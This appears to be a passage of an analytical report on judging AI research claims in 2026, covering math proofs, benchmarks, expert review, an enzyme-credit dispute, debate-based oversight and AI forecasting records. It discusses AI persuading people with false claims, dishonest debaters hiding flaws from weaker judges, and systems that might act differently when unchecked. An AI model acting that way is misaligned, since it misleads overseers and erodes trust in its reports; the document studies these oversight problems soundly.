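- They gave versions A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, so nobody had to guess which way the answer would go.
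- After nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution.
- They used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

Someone managing a research team makes decisions like these, and managers don't usually get credit for a proof. The decisions may still have been necessary. Nobody tested whether the same agents would have succeeded without this guidance.

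The Riemann proof involved more human mathematics. Alpöge says he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced me", he says, and supplied key steps, some of which he admits he is not yet expert in. The proof is evidence of what a specialist and an AI system can do together. It doesn't show whether Claude could have found the approach, or whether a mathematician who knew less about the subject could have made progress with Claude's help.

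OpenAI claims much more autonomy for its October release. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly all the results came from a single agent responding to a single prompt. How much people contributed depends on what the prompts contained, which could be anything from the bare problem to a detailed plan for solving it, and OpenAI did not publish them. thezvi quotes a line telling the model that it should produce a full solution even if the problem was "open", which encourages the model but gives it no mathematical help. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

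Now that the 722 manuscripts are public, a replication would have to avoid the same leaks as a backtest. Outsiders would need either new problems or the model version that OpenAI used, without access to later web pages.

Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the advisory group had urged companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power behind each result. OpenAI published average computing costs, the number of problems it had tried and summaries of some of the model's reasoning. It withheld the model's name, the prompts and the computing cost of each problem.

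### Attempts and budgets

To judge what a system can do with the next problem, readers need to know how many problems it has tried and how much each attempt cost. The table compares four efforts from 2026.

| Effort | Problems tried | Reported successes | Stated budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ten results, August | Not stated | 10 | About $2,000 each |
| OpenAI's Millennium effort, September | All six open Millennium problems and a few others | Navier–Stokes and the related problem without viscosity | About 300 billion tokens of output, 130 billion of them for Navier–Stokes |
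| OpenAI's manuscripts, October | About 4,000 | 372 families of results | On average, computing equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős, official run of GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | $300 or 72 hours each |

The August figures don't give a success rate. Willison (2026) remarked that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. If it tried 20 problems at that price, half the attempts worked and each solution cost $4,000 on average. If it tried 2,000, one attempt in 200 worked and the average was $400,000.

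For October, 372 successes in about 4,000 attempts suggests a success rate of roughly 9%. This is approximate because a family can contain several results, some results are partial progress, and OpenAI published only those it judged significant. The three hours are an average for the results, so they may not include failed attempts. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, all the attempts together would have taken about 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each family.

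The Navier–Stokes proof was far more expensive. OpenAI's researchers told Science News that it cost millions of dollars. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and the solution came 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI tried all the open Millennium problems and solved only this one, though it moved agents off the others once Navier–Stokes looked promising, so those attempts were not full trials. Without that context, someone who reads that an AI solved a Millennium problem in four days might expect the same model to solve others as quickly.

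Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models, fixed the problems and the budget for FrontierMath Erdős in advance. It selected 68 open Erdős problems and allowed a system $300 or 72 hours on each. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%) in the official run and reportedly five (7%) across all attempts, including those outside that run. The official run measures what a user could expect from one attempt at a known price, while the total shows what is possible with more attempts.

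Repeated attempts can greatly raise a system's chance of solving a problem. If it has a 3% chance on each independent try, it has a 26% chance of at least one success in ten tries and a 78% chance in 50. Real attempts are not independent, since a system that lacks a necessary idea may fail every time, so extra attempts usually help less than this. When Lean can reject the failures automatically, a company can make many attempts and publish only the success. Without Lean, an expert would have to read all 50 proofs to find a good one, and the budget should include the cost of that reading.

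Human mathematicians don't report their failed attempts, so nobody knows how many of them tried a given Erdős problem or for how long. This usually makes it impossible to compare the success rates of people and AI systems on open problems. If only a few people have spent a few afternoons on a problem, solving it is weak evidence of exceeding human ability. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have worked on since 1859, would be much stronger evidence.

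### Why a benchmark score says less

Before AI systems solved open problems, developers mostly measured mathematical ability with problems whose answers were known. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 was among the hardest of these tests. When the test launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best system scored about 5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. A review had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected Tier 4 set with 43 problems. If the recorded answer is wrong, a system that solves the problem correctly loses the point. But the corrections can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had wrong recorded answers, a system that solved every problem would have scored 58%, far above the 5% that the best system achieved.

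The improvement was therefore real, but a score close to 100% on such a test can't show that a system exceeds all human mathematicians, because somebody had to know each answer to mark it. The system may well have beaten any single person, since few mathematicians could solve problems from so many fields, and it probably worked much faster. FrontierMath also checks only the final answer, not a proof, so a system can score a point with an argument that a referee would reject.

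On Epoch AI's two tests, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of the Tier 4 problems, which people had already solved, but in the official run it solved only 3% of the Erdős problems, which no one was known to have solved. The $300 limit lowered the Erdős score, and the set may be unusually hard for AI because it excluded problems that earlier systems had solved. Even so, readers could not have predicted the Erdős score from the Tier 4 score alone.

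## Checking analysis that has neither a proof nor an outcome

Suppose an AI system advises an island's government that a naval blockade of the island would fail. No computer can verify that advice, and if nobody ever blockades the island, no event will show whether the advice was right. Many research conclusions and explanations of past events pose the same problem. People usually ask an expert whether such analysis is sound.

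### What an expert's approval is worth

An expert's approval is evidence that an analysis is sound only if the expert approves sound analyses more often than unsound ones. Suppose an expert reviews 100 analyses, half of them sound, and approves 40 of the sound ones and 10 of the unsound ones. Then 80% of the approved analyses are sound. But if the errors are too subtle for the expert to notice, they may approve 40 of the unsound ones too. An approved analysis then has a 50% chance of being sound, the same as before the review.

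The better the system is compared with the expert, the more of its errors will be of this subtle kind. The expert may also reject a sound analysis because it contradicts what the field believes. Nobody can measure either error rate directly on such questions, because that would require knowing which analyses are sound.

Persuasive writing can make approval misleading. If the unsound analyses are more persuasive, and the expert approves 45 of them but only 30 of the sound ones, an approved analysis has a 40% chance of being sound. This could happen without anyone intending it, because developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and those ratings reward whatever convinced the rater.

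### AI against champion debaters

AI systems are already more persuasive than people who argue for a living, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which 6,923 online participants held 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

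The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the positions, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of the debaters returned for a second round after about eight hours of coaching, during which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

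| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

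The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims per conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims explained only 75%, so false claims apparently helped too. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

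These participants were not experts, and they spent a median of 14 minutes on a conversation. A specialist with a week to check sources should catch more false claims, and the study didn't test whether AI can persuade specialists to approve bad analysis. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Even so, the results give reviewers good reason to distrust the feeling of being convinced, and to ask for a short answer whose claims they have time to look up.

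### Blind review

Scientific conferences often hide authors' names from reviewers, which prevents them from marking a paper down because an AI wrote it. In 2025, one of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) consider such acceptances weak evidence. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers independently. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. For example, if each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and they disagree on 25, they both accept only 12 or 13, about half of each committee's list.

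Generating papers is cheap, so a developer can also submit many and report only the acceptances. Blind reviewers typically have only a few hours for each paper.

### Questions whose answers only the authors know

Kirgis and colleagues therefore gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked authors of those papers to grade the results. The agents couldn't look up the findings, and the graders had spent months on the same questions. One paper was about controlling the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble its training data.

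The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and extra computing power for experiments. They did all the engineering, including debugging rented processors and running hundreds of experiments. But the authors scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents began with sensible ideas that resembled the authors' early approaches, but abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. On the data question, the agent dropped all six of its approaches within 14 hours and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

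The agents also asked other AI tools, and a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, to review their drafts. That copy never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats rather than changing their approach. This is only slightly encouraging for using AI as a reviewer, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well on two bad papers.

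The result is a test of quality, and its main weakness is that the graders were neither blind nor independent. They knew an AI had written the papers, may have preferred their own approach, and are coauthors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. They published the reviews so that others could check them. A stronger design would include a paper written by human researchers in the same six days, without telling the graders which was which. This would show how capable people score under the same conditions.

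Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same data question, made many of the same mistakes, so the failure was not limited to one model or harness. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test some of them. As with First Proof, an agent that succeeded would only match what people had already done.

### The disputed enzyme

Unpublished results protect a test only if they haven't reached the system. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a biological discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Researchers first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists later turned into a gene-editing tool, as an unusual pattern of repeats in DNA.

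Anthropic's agents looked for new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and picked 20 for closer study. One agent noticed that in some viruses that infect bacteria, the enzyme's gene sat beside a series of repeats and a gene for an unknown protein. Anthropic named this system ART. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and that the claimed novelty was the repeats and the additional protein.

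Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that his group had studied the same system for four years. The group had not published its findings, but he told elDiarioAR, in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, that Claude had access to his thesis manuscript, his laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators. Anthropic answered that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' input and that its biologists could not see such records, according to Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek!*.

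Mestre has suggested two explanations but admits he can't prove that Anthropic used his work. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes him as saying that information from his group may have entered the model's training. He thinks it more plausible that Anthropic's scientists contributed more prior knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that Anthropic's paper has six authors, four of whom are senior molecular biologists.

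Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues' *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* offers some evidence of how Claude made the find. In the session records, Claude examined the DNA directly and recognised the repeats, and signals inside the model responded to repeated DNA. This makes it less likely that Claude recited a memorised description. Having read about the system could still have helped in a subtler way, by making Claude more inclined to consider those repeats worth reporting.

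Different evidence would test each of Mestre's explanations. An outside auditor could search the training data for passages from his thesis and check what his account settings allowed. Publishing the full instructions to the agents would show how much the scientists had told them and let outsiders run the same instructions on another family of enzymes.

The dispute is about credit and prior information, and resolving it would hardly change what is known about ART. Other biologists can look for the repeats in the DNA sequences, and laboratory experiments may eventually show what the system does, which is still unknown. If Mestre's group did find the same system independently, the pattern is more credible, but Claude was not the first to find it. The dispute over the Kirgis study was about the quality of the work, not who had done it.

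### Splitting an answer into parts

Even if nobody can check an analysis as a whole, someone may be able to check parts of it. The advice about the blockade might include the claim that the island has 90 million barrels of oil and uses half a million a day, enough for 180 days. An official can check both figures and the division. Harder questions would remain, such as whether neighbouring countries would send supplies.

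Checking the parts of an analysis often exposes mundane errors. In *agents in biology*, Luebbert describes a test in which AI agents had to retrieve genetic sequences from a public virus database. Even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough to build a reliable dataset, but accuracy rose to nearly 100% when her team gave them a specialised tool. Any conclusion drawn from the faulty datasets would have been suspect, however well the model reasoned afterwards.

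Small error rates add up in a long analysis. If a conclusion depends on 20 steps, and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A reviewer who spot-checks five steps will probably find nothing wrong.

Even checking all 20 may not be enough, because the error can lie in how the parts fit together. Even if the paper that Nguyen rejected reported all its failed experiments correctly, they wouldn't show that no detector was possible. Checking the parts also can't reveal what the analysis leaves out. The island may have 180 days of oil, for example, but the analysis may omit that the tanks are beside a harbour that an enemy navy could shell on the first day.

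### Debate before a less able judge

A rival system has a reason to look for such gaps. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed using this incentive in a debate where two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge who knows less than either decides who wins. The proposal relies on the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

In the blockade example, the opposing system might reply that 60 million of the 90 million barrels are crude oil that the island's refineries can't process. The judge can check this by finding out what the refineries can process, without evaluating the whole strategy. If the objection is right, the usable fuel will last 60 days instead of 180.

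This can save a lot of checking. If an analysis depends on ten claims, each of those on ten more, and so on for six levels, there are a million claims at the bottom. An opponent who knows where the flaw is can lead the judge to it in six steps. Irving and colleagues describe the advantage using computational complexity. A judge with limited time who reads one argument can settle problems in a class called NP, whose solutions are quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is a much larger class. It includes working out who wins certain complicated games.

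Real debaters and judges make mistakes, so researchers have tested debate on questions with known answers. Irving and colleagues had two programs argue about which digit an image showed, revealing six pixels to a judge program. Michael and colleagues, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), had people argue about a story that the judge couldn't read. Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), used language models as the debaters in a similar test.

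| Experiment | Judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Image classifier | 59.4% (random pixels) | 88.9% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% (one adviser, who might argue for the wrong answer) | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% (no help) | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Weaker language models | 48% (no help) | 76% |

Debate does not always help. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not make people any better at answering hard questions about a text. In the experiments where debate did help, the debaters had a text that the judge had not seen, which is easier to share than greater ability. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind included tasks where the judge saw everything but was a weaker model. Judges still did better with debate than with a single adviser, but they did better than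 when answering alone only on some tasks.

Two studies from 2025 come closer to the situation that matters. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues had people judge disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Accuracy was 4 to 10% higher with two opposing AI advisers than with one. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues estimated how often weaker systems could successfully supervise one rated 400 Elo points higher, a gap at which the stronger chess player would be expected to score 91%. Supervision succeeded 51.7% of the time in their debate game and 9.4 to 13.5% in three other games. Arguing for the truth evidently helps the weaker side, but supervision by debate still failed almost half the time, so it can't by itself justify trusting an important answer.

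The best-known theoretical objection is that a dishonest debater can make an argument so long and tangled that nobody can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020 after experiments with human debaters. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but can't show the judge which step is wrong, so the judge has no reason to believe the honest debater. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a remedy in which one system breaks its claim into parts and the other assigns each part a probability. They proved that the honest debater can win without finding the flaw, provided that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. It is unknown whether real strategic or historical arguments meet that condition.

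Persuasiveness remains a problem too. Participants in the persuasion study heard only one side, and an opponent might have exposed many of the false claims. But the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a judge would have twice as many to check with two such systems. Limiting length would help, and so would marking which quotations appear in the source, as Khan and colleagues did. Neither measure helps if both debaters share a mistake. For example, if two copies of one model both believe the refineries can process the crude oil, neither will raise the issue.

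### From a record on checkable problems to the rest

In the debate experiments, researchers used questions whose answers they knew and hoped the method would work equally well on other questions. People make the same inference when they trust a system's strategic advice because it has solved hard math problems.

A system's accuracy on checkable questions is a sound basis for estimating its accuracy on the rest if the checkable ones are a random sample of all the questions. A tester who secretly knew the answers to a random 50 of an agency's 200 questions could use the system's accuracy on those 50 to estimate its accuracy on the other 150. In practice the sample is rarely random, because the features that make a question checkable, such as a short answer or quick feedback, also make it different from the others. Developers can train a system on millions of problems that a computer can mark,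 so the system may be much more accurate on those problems than on other kinds.

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents whose success at engineering was a poor guide to the quality of their research. Nine of 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, but the agents resolved all but one of them. They failed at deciding what evidence would answer the question and when to start again, which required judgement that the engineering did not.

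Results can vary widely even within one kind of checkable problem. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that more than 20% of two models' designs worked across 15 targets, but the rate for individual targets ranged from 0 to 90%, so a user with a new target would learn little from the average. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Anthropic Predicts 4 Ways AI Will Advance Scientific Discovery* describes a biology test on which Claude models solved most of the human-solvable problems either every time or never, while their results on harder problems varied much more between attempts. One correct answer to a hard problem is therefore weaker evidence that the model would solve it again.

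Inferring how well a system handles unchecked cases from how well it handles checked ones is safest for a step that is the same in both. If a system adds up fuel stocks correctly in a thousand checked cases, it will probably add them up correctly in the blockade analysis. Inferring weakness is also safer than inferring strength, since a system that often misjudges simple historical cases with known explanations is unlikely to do better on obscure ones. Neither inference holds if the system behaves differently when it can tell that nobody will check its answer. Testers can look for this by disguising questions they can check as ones they can't.

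A good record proves more when more of the new questions resemble the old ones. Suppose a system is right on 90% of checkable problems, and 40% of the questions someone wants answered are of the same kind. Out of every 100 questions, the system would answer 36 of those 40 correctly. If nothing is known about its accuracy on the other 60, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 36% to 96%.

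## Forecasts of when AI will pass human reasoners, and their record

People were predicting when AI would match the best human forecasters well before the parity announcement of July 2026. Bastani and colleagues quote a 2025 podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver expected this to take 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. The organisations that run live tests have instead calculated dates from the trend in scores.

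### Extending a line to the human score

The calculation fits a straight line to the best AI scores by model release date and extends it until it reaches the human score. On ForecastBench, GPT-4 (released in March 2023) had an adjusted Brier score of 0.131, and GPT-4.5 (February 2025) had 0.101. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best score was improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate the line would reach the superforecasters' 0.081 in November 2026.

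The projected date depends on where the trend line starts. To reach 0.081 in November 2026, the line must have been at about 0.109 in February 2025, so GPT-4.5 was ahead of the trend. If the line started at GPT-4.5's score and fell at the same rate, it would reach 0.081 in May 2026.

To get a range of dates by resampling, the analyst draws a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, then rescores the models, refits the line and records the new crossing date. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the dates form the interval, here December 2025 to January 2028. It extends further after the estimated date than before it because the waiting time is the gap divided by the rate of improvement. At a rate of 0.020 a year, the line would cross four months earlier, in July 2026, while at 0.012 it would cross seven months later, in June 2027. The interval accounts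 for chance in the choice of questions, but it assumes that the trend stays linear.

The Forecasting Research Institute updated these dates in January 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026) published projections for its own benchmark, FutureEval.

| AI would match or pass | Projected date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, dataset questions | May 2026 | AI systems matched them in May |
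| Superforecasters, market questions | April 2026 | One system ranked above them by July |
| Superforecasters, overall | October 2026 (December 2025 to September 2027) | Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them in July |
| Metaculus community | April 2026 | Unclear |
| Metaculus Pro Forecasters | Mid-2027 | Not yet due, but a team of ten bots was too close to the Pros to separate in spring and summer 2026 |

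The Forecasting Research Institute's dates were good, and Cowen's guess was much better than Silver's. But the July announcement described an easier milestone than the one projected, because a system becomes "statistically indistinguishable" from the superforecasters before its score equals theirs. If the gap has a standard error of 0.01, it is no longer significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level once it falls below about 0.016, which is a year's progress on the institute's trend. The institute's p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system implies that the system was still slightly behind overall.

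The 2025 projection was also based on models with basic prompts and no access to news, whereas Cassi's system uses a harness that searches for information. The projection had plain models reaching parity in October 2026. If a harness is equivalent to nine months of progress, as Metaculus estimated, systems with harnesses should have reached parity around January 2026. They took several months longer, so the projected date was right partly by luck.

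The same adjustment changes Metaculus's date for when AI will match its Pros, because that projection is for models run with one standard prompt. In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten extended the line on Metaculus's chart and added nine months for the harness. By that estimate, the best AI systems were at about 31 points and the top Pros at 36, with parity about six months away. The post warned that the nine-month estimate was about nine months old.

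The institute's overall date was later than its dates for both kinds of question, probably because different models set the records. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 led the AI systems on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 led on market questions, but overall parity requires one system that is good at both.

### How the line can mislead

A change of scale can make an extrapolated date badly wrong. An analyst in August 2026 who overlooked the drift that Dominus found in ForecastBench's index would have predicted that AI would match superforecasters on market questions in early 2028. The best AI had gained 0.8 points since April and was 3.7 points short of the superforecasters' April score, so at that rate it would have needed about 18 more months. But with both scores on the August scale, the AI was already a point ahead.

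ForecastBench's human baseline is also out of date. The human line is flat because the superforecasters last answered in 2024, so the crossing date is when AI would match the 2024 standard. Superforecasters can now use language models too, which may improve their forecasts. If they improved a quarter as fast as the AI systems, the gap would close at three-quarters of the projected speed, and a wait of 21 months would become 28.

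GPT-4.5 submitted the exact market price it had been given on 26 of 122 market questions, and its answers differed from the price by a median of half a percentage point. A model that improves by copying the price more closely will stop improving once its score matches the price's. The superforecasters had scored better than the price, so a trend line fitted to such models could not be relied on to continue up to the superforecasters' score.

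Even a system that makes its own forecasts will reach a limit, because some events are partly random. The limit varies by subject. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a clever enough forecaster could know almost everything relevant to some questions about AI's economic effects, but not to a sports match. The table shows how much an assumed limit matters. Each curve passes through the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and in the second and third rows the distance to the limit shrinks by a constant percentage each year.

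| Best possible Brier score | When AI reaches 0.081 |
|---|---|
| No limit, straight line | May 2026 |
| 0.070 | January 2028 |
| 0.080 | September 2031 |
| 0.081 | Never |

Two scores can't show which curve is right. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* objects that Astral Codex Ten trusted extrapolations of such progress too readily. The mid-2026 results make a plateau well below the human level unlikely on ForecastBench, but they don't show how far above that level the trend can continue.

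### What the superforecasters predicted about themselves

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports results published in February 2026 on when people expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on the benchmark. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. In a blog post, the institute called the superforecasters "the most bullish group".

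Good Judgment objects to that description. Many respondents who gave early dates also argued that beating the score would not mean much. Their reasons were similar to Good Judgment's and included the age of the human forecasts. One wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Another disagreed and expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard" for AI.

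Good Judgment quotes the explanations and rightly points out that predicting AI will soon pass a test is different from believing that the test measures forecasting skill. But if the superforecasters thought the test favoured AI and still said 2028, they presumably expected AI to take even longer to match them in a fair contest. No AI system had clearly beaten the score by July 2026, so the 2028 forecast wasn't yet wrong, but several systems were already close.

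### Three recorded misses

LEAP also covered LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the Hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030.

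However, a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant five solved. The 95% interval for that score is roughly 15 to 58%. Before GPT-5.2, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The question also resolves on the best score by any model, which favours high numbers. These points make the result less surprising, but the experts' forecast of 14% was still too low.

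An earlier miss concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 of the questions. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both tended to underestimate progress in AI but overestimate progress in climate technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their errors.

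The third miss is harder to establish. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September, and mathematicians believe it is technically correct, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). But Astral Codex Ten doesn't give the question's wording or resolution criteria. The 5% forecast was almost certainly a miss if a correct proof is enough, but it was too high if the Clay Mathematics Institute has to accept the solution, because the institute's rules made that practically impossible in 2026.

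LEAP's question uses the stricter standard. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland points out that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication. He therefore gave a 2% chance that AI would solve a problem, or substantially help to, by 2027. He gave a 40% chance for 2030, about twice the median forecast of either the experts or the superforecasters. None of the proofs announced in 2026 can meet the rule before late 2028, so the 2030 forecasts are still unresolved.

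Other versions of the question got very different answers. On Metaculus, the forecast for *AI solves Millennium Problem before July 2025* (clearthis and Caracoa) was 1%, and no solution came by that deadline. In November 2025, forecasters gave AI a 38% chance of solving the next problem to be solved, whenever that happens, in *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI* (isinlor, 2020). Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The Riemann proof wouldn't count, because a mathematician chose the approach. The median forecast on that question was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters.

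A survey of AI researchers is better evidence that experts underestimated progress in mathematics. More than 1,000 researchers answered it in December 2024, and their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

### One error or a faulty method?

Astral Codex Ten gives two explanations for such misses. One is that progress in AI affects many questions at once, so forecasters who misjudged its speed got many of them wrong for the same reason. The other is that good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which fails when change is fast.

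Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that AI progress will be fast. Ten milestones each have a 90% chance of being reached if progress is fast and a 5% chance if it isn't. The correct forecast for each milestone is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5% = 22%.

| | Fast progress | Ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 20% | 80% |
| Milestones the forecasts add up to | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Milestones reached on average | 9 | 0.5 |

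This forecaster is perfectly calibrated over many such periods, since 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 2.2. But in any one period the forecaster looks either far too cautious about AI or too optimistic. The chance of reaching at least nine milestones is about 1 in 7 because the milestones are linked, whereas it would be about 1 in 100,000 if they were unrelated. So ten misses in the same direction are weak evidence of a faulty method when one cause could explain them all.

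The excuse works only once, because after nine of the ten milestones have been reached, this forecaster should be almost certain that progress is fast and give each of the next ten about a 90% chance. If the forecasts stay near 22% and the next nine milestones are also reached, the forecaster has failed to learn, unless progress has sped up again. So the two explanations can be tested by checking whether forecasters repeated the error after seeing it.

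The record is mixed. The 2022 tournament underestimated AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that in a later survey, the median forecasts for 2025 were about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, and on FrontierMath, but about 20 points too low on the cybersecurity test Cybench. The LEAP experts were far too low again at the end of 2025, by which time the earlier misses were well known, so the better results in the survey may not mean that forecasters are learning.

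Todd attributes his errors to two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also expected scores to rise by equal amounts, when an increase from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in a year, someone who expects another two points will forecast 6%. If it keeps doubling, it will be 8% the next year and 32% two years after that. Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes, but he scored them himself and few of the later ones had resolved.

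Past frequencies are especially unhelpful for the Millennium Problems. Mayland estimates that the seven problems have been around for an average of about 100 years, and people have solved one. That is one solution in about 700 problem-years, so the chance of someone solving one of the six open problems in a given year would be 6/700, or about 0.9%. A forecaster who raised this to 5% because of AI would still have been badly surprised. Mayland's 40% for 2030 came mainly from other evidence. The head of Google DeepMind had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems.

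Reasoning from trends in computing power doesn't guarantee a more accurate date. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when AI would match human abilities generally. She correctly expected more computing power to keep improving AI, but the post argues that her central date, in the 2050s, now looks about 20 years too late. According to Todd, the *AI 2027* scenario, which predicted very fast progress, did better, since events have moved 70 to 90% as quickly as it described. However, people who always expect fast progress will look most accurate after a fast period, whatever their method.

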